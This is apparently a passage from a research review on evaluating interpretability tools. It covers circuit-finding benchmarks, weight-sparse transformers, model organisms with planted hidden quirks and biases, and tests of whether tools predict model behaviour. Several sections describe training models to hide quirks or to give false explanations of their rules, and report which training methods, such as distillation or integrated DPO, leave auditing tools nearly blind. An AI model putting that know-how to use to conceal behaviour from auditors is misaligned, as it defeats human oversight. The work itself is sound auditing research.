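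A method might make the same kind of error on natural models even if its rank among methods changes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) broke down the errors of edge attribution patching, its integrated-gradients version and a new method, CircuitLasso, on InterpBench's 16 main cases. Between 72% and 81% of each method's errors were true edges it missed, and the rest were false edges it added. On the natural indirect-object task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly found that no combination of method and score recovered the full published circuit. That circuit isn't a reliable ground truth, so the parallel is only suggestive, but automatically found circuits in natural models are probably incomplete.

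### One task on five networks

A direct test of whether method rankings transfer is to run the same methods on the same task in constructed and natural networks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this for indirect object identification in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained one InterpBench-style transformer with a known circuit and also used four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

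The constructed network has an answer key, so its score is AUROC over edges. The natural models have none, and for them Mueller and colleagues measured whether a circuit behaves like the whole model. Let m be the gap between the model's scores for the original answer and the alternative one. Then

```
faithfulness = (m of circuit − m of empty circuit) / (m of full model − m of empty circuit)
```

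If the gap is 4 for the full model, 0 when everything is overwritten and 3 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.75, which is 0.25 below a perfect match of 1. The *circuit-model distance*, for which 0 is the best score, is roughly the average of how far faithfulness is from 1, in either direction, over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

Mueller and colleagues scored seven methods on all five networks. These include the edge methods, node-based versions, and *information flow routes*, which keeps an edge if the sender's output is similar to the receiver's input and runs no interventions.

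| Method | Constructed network (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (distance, lower is better) | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution, average replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Edge attribution, swapped replacements | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
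| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

A rank correlation measures how well two such columns agree, and is 1 if they put the methods in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With the random scores left out, the correlation between every pair of the four natural models is between 0.93 and 1.00. The constructed network's ranking correlates with theirs at 0.47 for GPT-2, 0.62 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen and Gemma. With seven methods, a correlation below about 0.79 can't be distinguished from chance at the usual 5% level. The ranking therefore carried over well between the natural models on this task, but only loosely, if at all, from the constructed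 network to the natural ones.

Mueller and colleagues ran three more methods on the constructed network and the two smallest natural models. Including them leaves the correlation with Qwen at 0.65 but lowers the correlation with GPT-2 to −0.03. Most of that drop comes from exact activation patching, which measures each edge's effect directly instead of estimating it. It was the best method on GPT-2, with a distance of 0.02, and the worst on the constructed network, where its AUROC of 0.28 was below that of random scores. It also did poorly on Qwen. Because the method is slow, Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain these results.

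The practical consequences are milder than the correlations suggest. A research group that picked the best method on the constructed network would have chosen integrated gradients over activations, which was also first or nearly first on all four natural models. Choosing a method from the middle of the ranking would have been riskier. Information flow routes tied with one of the best methods on the constructed network but did worse than random scores on Gemma and Llama. Results also depend on the task. On easy school science questions in Llama, the winning method had a distance of 0.30, while plain edge attribution patching with swapped replacements had 0.11.

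These figures can't show whether the loose agreement is due to the networks or to the measures. A method scores well on AUROC by listing every edge in the key, and on circuit-model distance by reproducing the model's behaviour, which an incomplete circuit may do very well. Results on the natural models may agree with one another partly because they share a measure. Scoring the constructed network by circuit-model distance as well would separate the two explanations. The comparison also includes only one constructed network, and four of the seven methods are closely related. Most importantly, the natural-model columns do not measure accuracy. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to tell whether a circuit in a natural model is complete, so even a perfect correlation would have shown only that accuracy on a constructed network predicts faithfulness on a natural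 one.

A later contest based on MIB, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), did not remove this difficulty. Entries that combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable contributions did particularly well on circuits, but their gains were in faithfulness. A larger comparison across compiled, semi-natural and ordinarily trained transformers should now be practical, since *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen circuit-finding algorithms and six ways of assessing circuits in one library.

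### Networks trained to be readable

On the third rung, the models learn their own circuits instead of being given one chosen in advance. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix, and in their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a person can sometimes read a network's algorithm off its weights.

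Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two next tokens, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models with the same overall performance. Deleting just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is as small as a single neuron. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

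A researcher had to work out each circuit read in this way, so it is not an answer key like InterpBench's. Gao and colleagues checked the circuits by ablation, but they think full confidence requires a stricter test. Still, the circuits are small enough to yield precise predictions. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the sparse model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. This average shrinks as the text grows. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give 0.02, less than a single bracket gives in a short text. So a long nested list should make the model close only one bracket. It did, and such lists caused the same error in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

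The dense models could have failed here for other reasons, since small models often do worse on long inputs. If a similar edit had lengthened the text without weakening the average and left the answer unchanged, the result would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. Still, the prediction was based on a mechanism found in one kind of network and held in another, which is stronger evidence than a similar accuracy curve.

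Gao and colleagues also linked the two kinds of network directly by training a sparse model together with *bridges*, simple maps that translate activations between it and an existing dense model at every layer. Training encouraged runs that began in one network and continued in the other to match the dense model's outputs. They then picked a channel in the sparse model that seemed to encode whether a quotation mark was single or double, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

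The bridges show that a readable variable in the sparse model corresponds to something that affects the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes the variable in the same way. Some success was likely, because training had already pushed the two networks to work interchangeably. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They chose the nodes by hand, and they chose the three circuits they interpreted in detail partly because those circuits looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

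A tool that reads sparse weights does not necessarily work on dense ones either. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the same procedure to sparse and dense models, including Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match frontier models. Any transfer to frontier models will therefore have to rely on bridges or on mechanisms that both kinds of network happen to share.

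## Hidden behaviours planted by more and less realistic training

Researchers who study hidden behaviours also use models that range from less to more realistic. The least realistic acquired a quirk through narrow fine-tuning, and the others acquired it in ways closer to ordinary training. Researchers can always check a tool's answer because someone planted the quirk in every model, which they could not do for circuits in ordinary language models. However, none of these models tests a tool on mechanisms that arose naturally.

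### Why narrow fine-tuning makes a test easy

Minder and colleagues ran a narrowly fine-tuned model and its original on the same general texts and averaged the differences between their activations. The average often pointed to the quirk. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, applied the method to models that had learned false facts about cake baking from invented documents, and the average difference decoded into tokens such as "Cooking", "Ingredient" and "recipe". Minder and colleagues also used *activation steering*, adding an enlarged copy of the difference to a model's activations while it was writing, which often produced text that revealed the quirk.

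A simple calculation shows why averaging works so well. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation on every text x by the same small shift b, plus a part e(x) that varies from text to text:

```
fine-tuned activation on x = original activation on x + b + e(x)
```

If b has length 0.1 and e(x) has length 1, the shift b can't be seen on a single text. But over 10,000 unrelated texts, the varying parts e(x) largely cancel, and their average has a length of only about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The shift stays at 0.1, which is ten times as long.

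A tool can pass such a test by detecting only that all the activations are shifted slightly towards baking, without finding out when or how the model gives false advice. An ordinary model learned thousands of behaviours together, so any average would mix their shifts, and there is usually no second model that differs from it only in the behaviour of interest. Minder and colleagues found that the traces faded when they mixed unrelated data into the fine-tuning, even at one unrelated example for every ten about the quirk.

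The AuditBench models of Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest that the training recipe affects how easily a quirk can be read. Each quirk comes in several versions made by different recipes, and some versions were easier to read than others. But the versions also differed in how often they showed the quirk, which may explain the result better than how the training stored it.

### One quirk, seven training methods

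Szablewski and colleagues dealt with this problem by matching how often the quirk appears. They used three harmless quirks: eight false facts about cake baking (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used up to seven methods to plant each quirk in OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data and procedure are public.

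Six of the methods train the finished model further. The training data are transcripts that show the quirk, documents that describe it, or pairs of responses, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. Training on pairs, called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. The integrated method instead repeats OLMo's own DPO stage, a late part of its ordinary training, with some pairs changed or added to favour the quirk. These make up less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs, so the model learns the quirk alongside everything else in this stage.

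The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on validation prompts. They then measured the final rates on 435 separate test prompts. In the OLMo models, the false baking facts appeared in 23–31% of responses, the preference for Italian food in 9–15%, and submarines in 75–81% (up from 21% in the unmodified model). On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared at most 1% of the time. A language model that read only ordinary outputs could rarely guess the quirk, except in the submarine models trained on documents, which the main results exclude.

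The full collection contains 61 trained models, some based on Google's Gemma 3 1B, and 96 *distilled students*. To make a student, the researchers trained a clean model of the other type on a quirky teacher's responses. They used different base models because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits through hidden signals in the text.

They tried four tools: activation oracles, activation steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. In the main tests, they applied every tool to the difference between a quirky model and the model it came from. The oracle received differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and answered general questions about what those differences contained. A language model that did not know the quirk tried to identify it from these answers, and a judge graded the guess. The test for the lenses was easier because the judge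 already knew the quirk. The judge picked out the relevant words among the 100 most probable tokens and added up their probabilities, so a high score means the quirk is visible to somebody who knows what to look for.

Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on trained models, but only 16.3% of the time on distilled students that showed the quirk about as often. The rate for students was 28.9% if the teacher had learned from transcripts, 21.7% if it had learned from documents and 5.6% if it had learned by DPO. Szablewski and colleagues estimated that chance alone could produce up to 6.4% in some comparisons, so the oracles found practically nothing in the students of DPO teachers. The oracles' success rate was also low on models with an integrated quirk, at 10.8%. In every family, these models had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for both oracles and steering.

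Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student is harder to read because it trains only on its teacher's responses, where the quirk appears in otherwise ordinary prose, and never sees the odd, artificial data that the teacher trained on. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. Distillation alone doesn't always hide a quirk. Students of models that were merely instructed to show the quirk were often quite easy to read, though some of them also showed it where they should not have.

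### Rankings that did not carry over

In the logit-lens results for OLMo, the order of the training methods differs considerably between quirks, so realism does not have the same effect on every quirk. The table gives the average probability on quirk-related tokens, in per cent, at whichever of three layers gave the highest value.

| Training method | Submarines | Italian food | Cake baking |
|---|---|---|---|
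| Transcripts only | 68.7 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 16.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| DPO only | 20.8 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 9.5 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Integrated DPO | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| Documents only | left out | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| Documents, mixed with unrelated data | left out | 0.12 | 2.1 |

For the submarine quirk, the model trained only on transcripts is about twenty times easier to read than the integrated one. For the Italian-food quirk, the integrated model scores highest and the transcript models are near the bottom. Across the five methods that all three quirks share, the rank correlation between the submarine and Italian-food scores is −0.9, which means the order is almost completely reversed.

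Five methods are too few to establish a correlation, and many of the smaller figures are no higher than noise. The integrated model's 2.4% for Italian food comes from a middle layer where Szablewski and colleagues considered nearly all readings to be noise. The reversal doesn't depend entirely on that layer, though. At the last layer, which produced all the submarine figures, the model trained by DPO on mixed data scored far higher than both transcript models on Italian food but lower than both on submarines.

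Changing the base model also changed some rankings of the training methods. For oracles and steering, the rankings on OLMo and Gemma were similar for Italian food, partly similar for submarines and clearly different for cake baking. When the researchers generated new training data for the submarine quirk, the resulting models were generally harder to interpret, and the ranking changed again. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training is probably not the main cause of these changes, but the researchers tested this only on cake baking, where most tools already found little.

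Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. Across eight comparisons with the oracle, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. This is surprising given what Minder and colleagues found, since Szablewski and colleagues used ten times as much unrelated data. Adding ordinary conversations to make a test harder may therefore have the opposite effect.

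Access to the original model also helped a great deal. Wherever there was a real signal, oracles and the logit lens did better on the difference between the trained model's activations and the original's than on the trained model's activations alone. Sparse autoencoders found almost nothing on unrelated prompts, even with the original model for comparison, and only one of twelve Gemma models scored above the noise. They had helped teams in the blind auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, but on a different model and under different conditions.

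These results make it hard to say what it would mean for these tools' accuracy to transfer to natural mechanisms. The same oracle procedure can score 41% or 16% on models that behave similarly, depending on how the researchers trained them. An average over models with planted behaviours mostly reflects which training methods the collection includes, so there is no good reason to expect the same figure on natural mechanisms.

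### When more natural models are easier to read

The low scores of integrated and distilled models suggest that quirks become harder to find as training becomes more realistic. Wang and colleagues found a result that points the other way. They argue that a model organism should do more than show its quirk, because training can damage a model in ways that affect the tools. They therefore compare each organism with its original on four further measures:

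- general knowledge, as accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test
- chat quality, as a language model's grades on a set of conversations called MT-Bench
- naturalness of written reasoning, meaning how often a judge can tell the organism's solutions to maths problems from the original's (50% is chance)
- naturalness of activations, meaning what share of the tokens decoded from the average activation difference have to do with the quirk (ideally none)

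They applied these measures to 19 of the OLMo models and reran the oracle and the logit lens on them. The quirk was easier to read with the logit lens in models that had stayed closer to the original. Within each quirk, the logit lens score had a rank correlation of +0.76 with MMLU accuracy, +0.61 with chat quality and +0.58 with the naturalness of written reasoning.

These correlations hold only when the lens reads a model's own activations. When the lens read differences from the original model's activations, its correlation with MMLU was +0.16. The oracle's correlation with MMLU was −0.08 on differences and −0.31 on the model's own activations. With 19 models, none of these three correlations can be distinguished from zero. Most of the +0.76 correlation also comes from DPO models scoring higher than transcript and document models on knowledge, chat quality and the lens. That correlation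 could therefore be an effect of DPO and have little to do with knowledge.

Both findings can be true because the tools were applied to different things. Of the five submarine models, the integrated one scored lowest (3.4%) when Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the difference between the trained and original models' activations, but highest (0.08%) when they applied it to the trained model's own activations. The difference shows how far training moved the model, so it is small when training leaves the model close to its original. The model's own activations show what it represents now, and a model that has kept its general abilities may represent the subject of its quirk more clearly. Wang and colleagues found that DPO versions of the submarine models brought up tokens such as "sub", "Cruiser" and "Mines", while transcript versions produced fewer and vaguer ones.

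The second half of this explanation is still a guess, and the effect may be too weak to matter in practice. A score of 0.08% means relevant words received less than a thousandth of the probability, and Szablewski and colleagues found such readings were no higher than noise. An auditor who did not know the quirk would probably learn nothing from them.

Wang and colleagues also tested their measures on models they trained themselves. They planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and recommending low doses for Asian patients. They then gave 163 successful models to an automated auditor. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models that kept more of their medical knowledge (correlation +0.49), but for the gender bias, it revealed less in models that kept more of their chat quality (−0.40).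 The direction of the relationship therefore depended on the planted bias and the measure of naturalness.

Tools did not always help the auditor. All three that Wang and colleagues tried improved its results on the race bias, but steering towards honesty worsened its results on the age bias. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found that a tool can produce informative output without improving an auditor's conclusions. Without any tools, the auditor tended to do better on clinical models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of +0.79.

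### Why naturalness is not one scale

Researchers can't predict a tool's accuracy on ordinary models by ranking test models from least to most natural and extending the trend, because one model can be more natural than another in one respect and less natural in a different one. The cake-baking models are an example. The version trained only on documents chats about as well as the original (5.24 against 5.34 on MT-Bench), but 22.5% of the tokens decoded from its activation difference are about its quirk. The version trained on transcripts mixed with unrelated data has no such tokens, but it scores only 3.85 on MT-Bench. A tool could do well on either version for reasons that don't apply to the other.

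Mixing in chat data is the usual remedy for one kind of damage, but it can cause another. In all six comparisons on the clinical models, it made the written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, partly because the models picked up the layout and style of the added data.

There is a further difficulty at the natural end of the scale. These measures define naturalness as similarity to the original model. Wang and colleagues improved their organisms by averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

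```
merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights
```

In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 restored some of the model's medical accuracy and left the bias about as frequent. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too rare to count as successfully planted. At q = 0 the merged model is the original, which scores perfectly on every measure of naturalness but has no planted bias. The end of the scale therefore differs from the case of interest, which is a model that acquired the behaviour in ordinary training.

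Measuring how similar test models are to the original still helps find damaged ones, but it can't show how a tool's accuracy would change on a behaviour that developed alongside the rest of the network.

### What a tool can add to asking the model

A model may reveal its behaviour when asked, however realistic its training was, in which case an interpretability tool adds little. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by controlling what models say about themselves. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. The tasks include deciding whether to buy a car, given its brand, price and other details, and whether to violate a safety policy. Each case lists ten facts, and the rule uses one to four of them.

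A third of the models learned to add a true explanation of their rule, and another third learned to add a false explanation that cites facts the rule ignores. The rest were not trained to give explanations. For each model, a language model received ten decisions, in most conditions with extra information about them, and wrote down the rule it inferred. Another language model then used that rule to predict 90 more decisions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

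| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

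Gradient attribution and relevance patching, a more elaborate method from the same family, were the only tools that reliably helped. When the model's explanation was missing or false, they raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points over the no-tool baseline. When the explanation was true, they still beat the baseline, but asking the model worked better, at 81.8% against 79.4%. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so most of the small differences among the other tools mean little.

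Zhong and colleagues investigated why most tools failed. For the car task, they used each tool's output to score the importance of each fact. Whether the rule used a fact explained about 56% of the variation in the scores from relevance patching, but only 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored, regardless of whether the rule used it. A tool can therefore describe the input quite accurately without showing how the model reaches its decision.

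They also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on X. Acc\* is the accuracy of an ideal predictor that makes the best possible use of what it receives. Then

```
Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V)  ≤  √( I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2 )
```

Here I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the tool's output adds about the decision when the decisions seen, the explanation and the new case are already known.

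One way to derive the limit is to compare the ideal predictor's probability of "yes" with the tool (p) and without it (q). The two accuracies differ on average by at most the average gap between p and q. Pinsker's inequality limits that gap to the square root of half the information gained, and averaging over all cases gives the formula.

The bound is most useful when the information is zero. If a model truthfully states its whole rule, then V and X already determine Y, and no tool can improve on an ideal reader of the explanation. A test on such a model would make even a perfect tool look useless. If researchers don't check what the model says when asked, a tool that only recovers what the model would have said will look impressive. AuditBench's training against admissions therefore matters, and a no-tool baseline should include a real attempt to question the model.

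In other cases the bound restricts very little. A gain of 5 points requires only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information per decision, compared with about 0.69 for a fair yes-or-no choice. The bound also applies to ideal predictors, so a tool could still help a real auditor who had overlooked something in the explanation. Zhong and colleagues did not measure that kind of help, because the predictors who received a tool's output did not also receive the model's explanation.

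The uplift also depends on how difficult the test is. With three example decisions instead of ten, relevance patching gave an advantage of about 10 points where explanations were missing or false. With ten examples and rules that use four facts, every method scored around 60% and the advantage shrank to under 4 points. A gain of 5 points on one test is therefore not a reliable estimate of the gain in an audit of a naturally trained model.

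### What can be inferred from a ladder

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in a setting this simple are unlikely to succeed in real audits. This seems reasonable for tools that need a clear signal, but a tool can also fail in a simple setting because of how the test models were made. The released Pando models had lost some of their chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO on the same rules. The logit lens improved most on models that recovered most of their knowledge and chat quality, and changes in the four naturalness measures explained about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. In one case where the brand of car mattered most, four of five attempts using the lens before retraining produced a rule about price alone. After retraining, four of five produced a rule that included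 the brand.

Comparing different models without retraining them would have been misleading. Among the 80 released models, those with better general abilities had rules that were easier to recover. But this was true even for predictors who saw only ten decisions and never used a tool, so the model's general abilities could not have helped them. Wang and colleagues attributed the pattern to the rules themselves, because simple rules are easier to guess and also seem to damage a model's general abilities less when it learns them. The correlations were no longer significant after they controlled for the rule's complexity. Retraining a model on the same rule avoids this problem, and studies that compare rungs need a similar precaution.

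With such precautions, the oracle's drop in accuracy from 41.1% to 16.3% between rungs shows that its success depends on something about how the model acquired the quirk, even when the quirk appears equally often. Natural mechanisms also arose in a different way, so 41.1% can't serve as an estimate of the oracle's accuracy on them. The drop doesn't prove that the oracle fails on natural mechanisms, though, because they may resemble those in the easier models in whatever respect affects its accuracy.

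If a tool's accuracy stays level as the planted behaviours become more realistic, that is weaker evidence than a drop, because the tool might still fail on natural behaviours. Suppose accuracy has a 90% chance of staying level if the tool transfers to natural behaviours, and a 50% chance if it does not. Level accuracy then multiplies the odds of transfer by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while a drop multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, a fivefold reduction. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance will be similar whenever a tool that fails on natural mechanisms has a good chance of passing every planted test.

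That chance is considerable because even the most realistic planted models share features that natural ones may lack. Researchers chose a behaviour that can be described in one sentence, wrote training examples specifically for it, and kept a closely related model without it. The integrated method changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to be harder to find if they are planted earlier, for example while the model is first learning language, but they have not tested this. Planting quirks at that stage, and testing tools without giving them access to the original model, would make a flat line more convincing.

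## Predicting how prompt edits change natural behaviour

Researchers can score an explanation of natural behaviour by testing whether it helps someone predict what the model will do on altered prompts. They can check the predictions just by running the model on those prompts. An explanation that helps has *counterfactual simulatability*.

### Scoring explanations by the predictions they support

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should then expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, it is right about penguins, but its explanation was a poor guide to how it answers such questions.

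Chen and colleagues use two scores. Let C\* be the set of altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Then

```
precision  = share of questions in C* where the reader's prediction matches the model's answer
generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C*
```

The second score is needed because an explanation could be very precise and yet apply only to near-copies of the original question.

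The explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for their answers to multi-step yes-or-no questions had a precision of 77% to 84%. For instance, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find. How convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to its precision (a correlation of about 0.02). This is a reason for caution in interpretability too, where researchers often judge a tool's output by how much sense it makes.

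A precision of 80% means little without a baseline. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues ran their test only with explanations. The 2026 study has people predict before and after seeing the explanation, and the difference between the two scores is the explanation's uplift.

### From user conversations to testable claims

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, measured uplift in this way for interpretability tools, on behaviours that nobody had planted. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline in which language models do most of the work. It has four steps:

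1. *Sample.* The model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About nine in ten prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour and stays fixed from then on.
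3. *Investigate.* An Opus 4.6 agent tests possible causes in roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each experiment it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the fixed question about every response.
4. *Verify.* A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues average five such scores and keep investigations that reach 8.

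One investigation concerned a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user had asked it to explain an animation script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The error rate was still about 93% with all the surrounding code removed, which rules out the rest of the script as the cause. Gemma apparently relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic, since only 1 of 30 responses contained the error when the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was still about 57%.

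Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results of single edits as the answer key, rather than these explanations, because they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong. Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by 50 points or more and as false if it moved the rate by 15 or less, and they leave out edits with effects in between. With 30 responses per prompt, the standard error of the measured change is at most about 13 points, so few claims should be mislabelled by chance. The false claims are still plausible, since the agent had thought each of those edits worth testing.

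For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues first dropped claims with a vague mechanism and balanced the true and false ones, which left 1,637. They then had an agent repeat each edit and kept the 1,433 claims whose results replicated. Finally, they removed claims whose edits had changed several things at once, which left 1,294. The first filter favours behaviours whose cause is easy to state, and removes cases like a story in which the hero's name changes after any small rewording.

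An investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus fees, and a full run about $3,300, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Half of the $1.90 pays for the experiments, and most of the rest pays for the five verification scores. Karvonen and colleagues think one score would have been enough.

### No uplift from three tools

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 reads a conversation and one claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. The baseline predictor has only this information, while three others can also query a tool up to five times. The tool is an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The natural-language autoencoder (for Gemma, the one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released) describes the activations at up to 32 token positions per query. The sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32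 positions. All three kinds of tool had already helped auditors find planted quirks.

The table shows how well each predictor ranked Gemma's true claims above the false ones, measured by AUROC.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
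| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool raised any predictor's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools also did not improve scores on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or on the same model when it reasoned in writing before answering. Nor did they help on Gemma's full set of 4,433 claims, so the filters do not explain the lack of improvement.

Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to get more out of the tools, but none produced any uplift. They allowed between 2 and 10 queries per claim and between 16 and 64 positions per query. Opus's AUROC differed from the baseline by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. (For the natural-language autoencoder in the main setting, this comparison gives −0.012 and the table gives −0.006, so differences of this size mean little.) They also rewrote the instructions by hand and had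 Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool. For short conversations, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token at once.

### Causes that are already in the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with planted quirks to where the useful information is. A planted quirk, such as the secret word "tree", shows up as content foreign to the prompt, so an auditor only has to notice that it is out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the names `max` and `min`. A tool may well show that the model represents those names, but they are already visible in the prompt. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing whether they *cause* the mistake.

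The tools hardly ever supply that link. For 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for an explicit statement that the edited feature causes the behaviour. It found one for only three claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token, including those the predictor had not asked about, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These hints carried some information, but adding them to the baseline's predictions improved the AUROC by just 0.001, so nearly all of that information was already visible in the conversation.

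The interpretability tools did influence the predictor, and sometimes they made its predictions worse. In one case from an earlier run, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. However, xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. The predictor therefore concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity, and it lowered its probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

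The tool helped in another case, where Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot write text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that stressing the need for natural-language replies would change this advice. The autoencoder's descriptions did not mention the difference between models that write text and models that only encode it. The predictor took this as evidence that the reminder would not change the advice and lowered its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25. The advice stayed the same.

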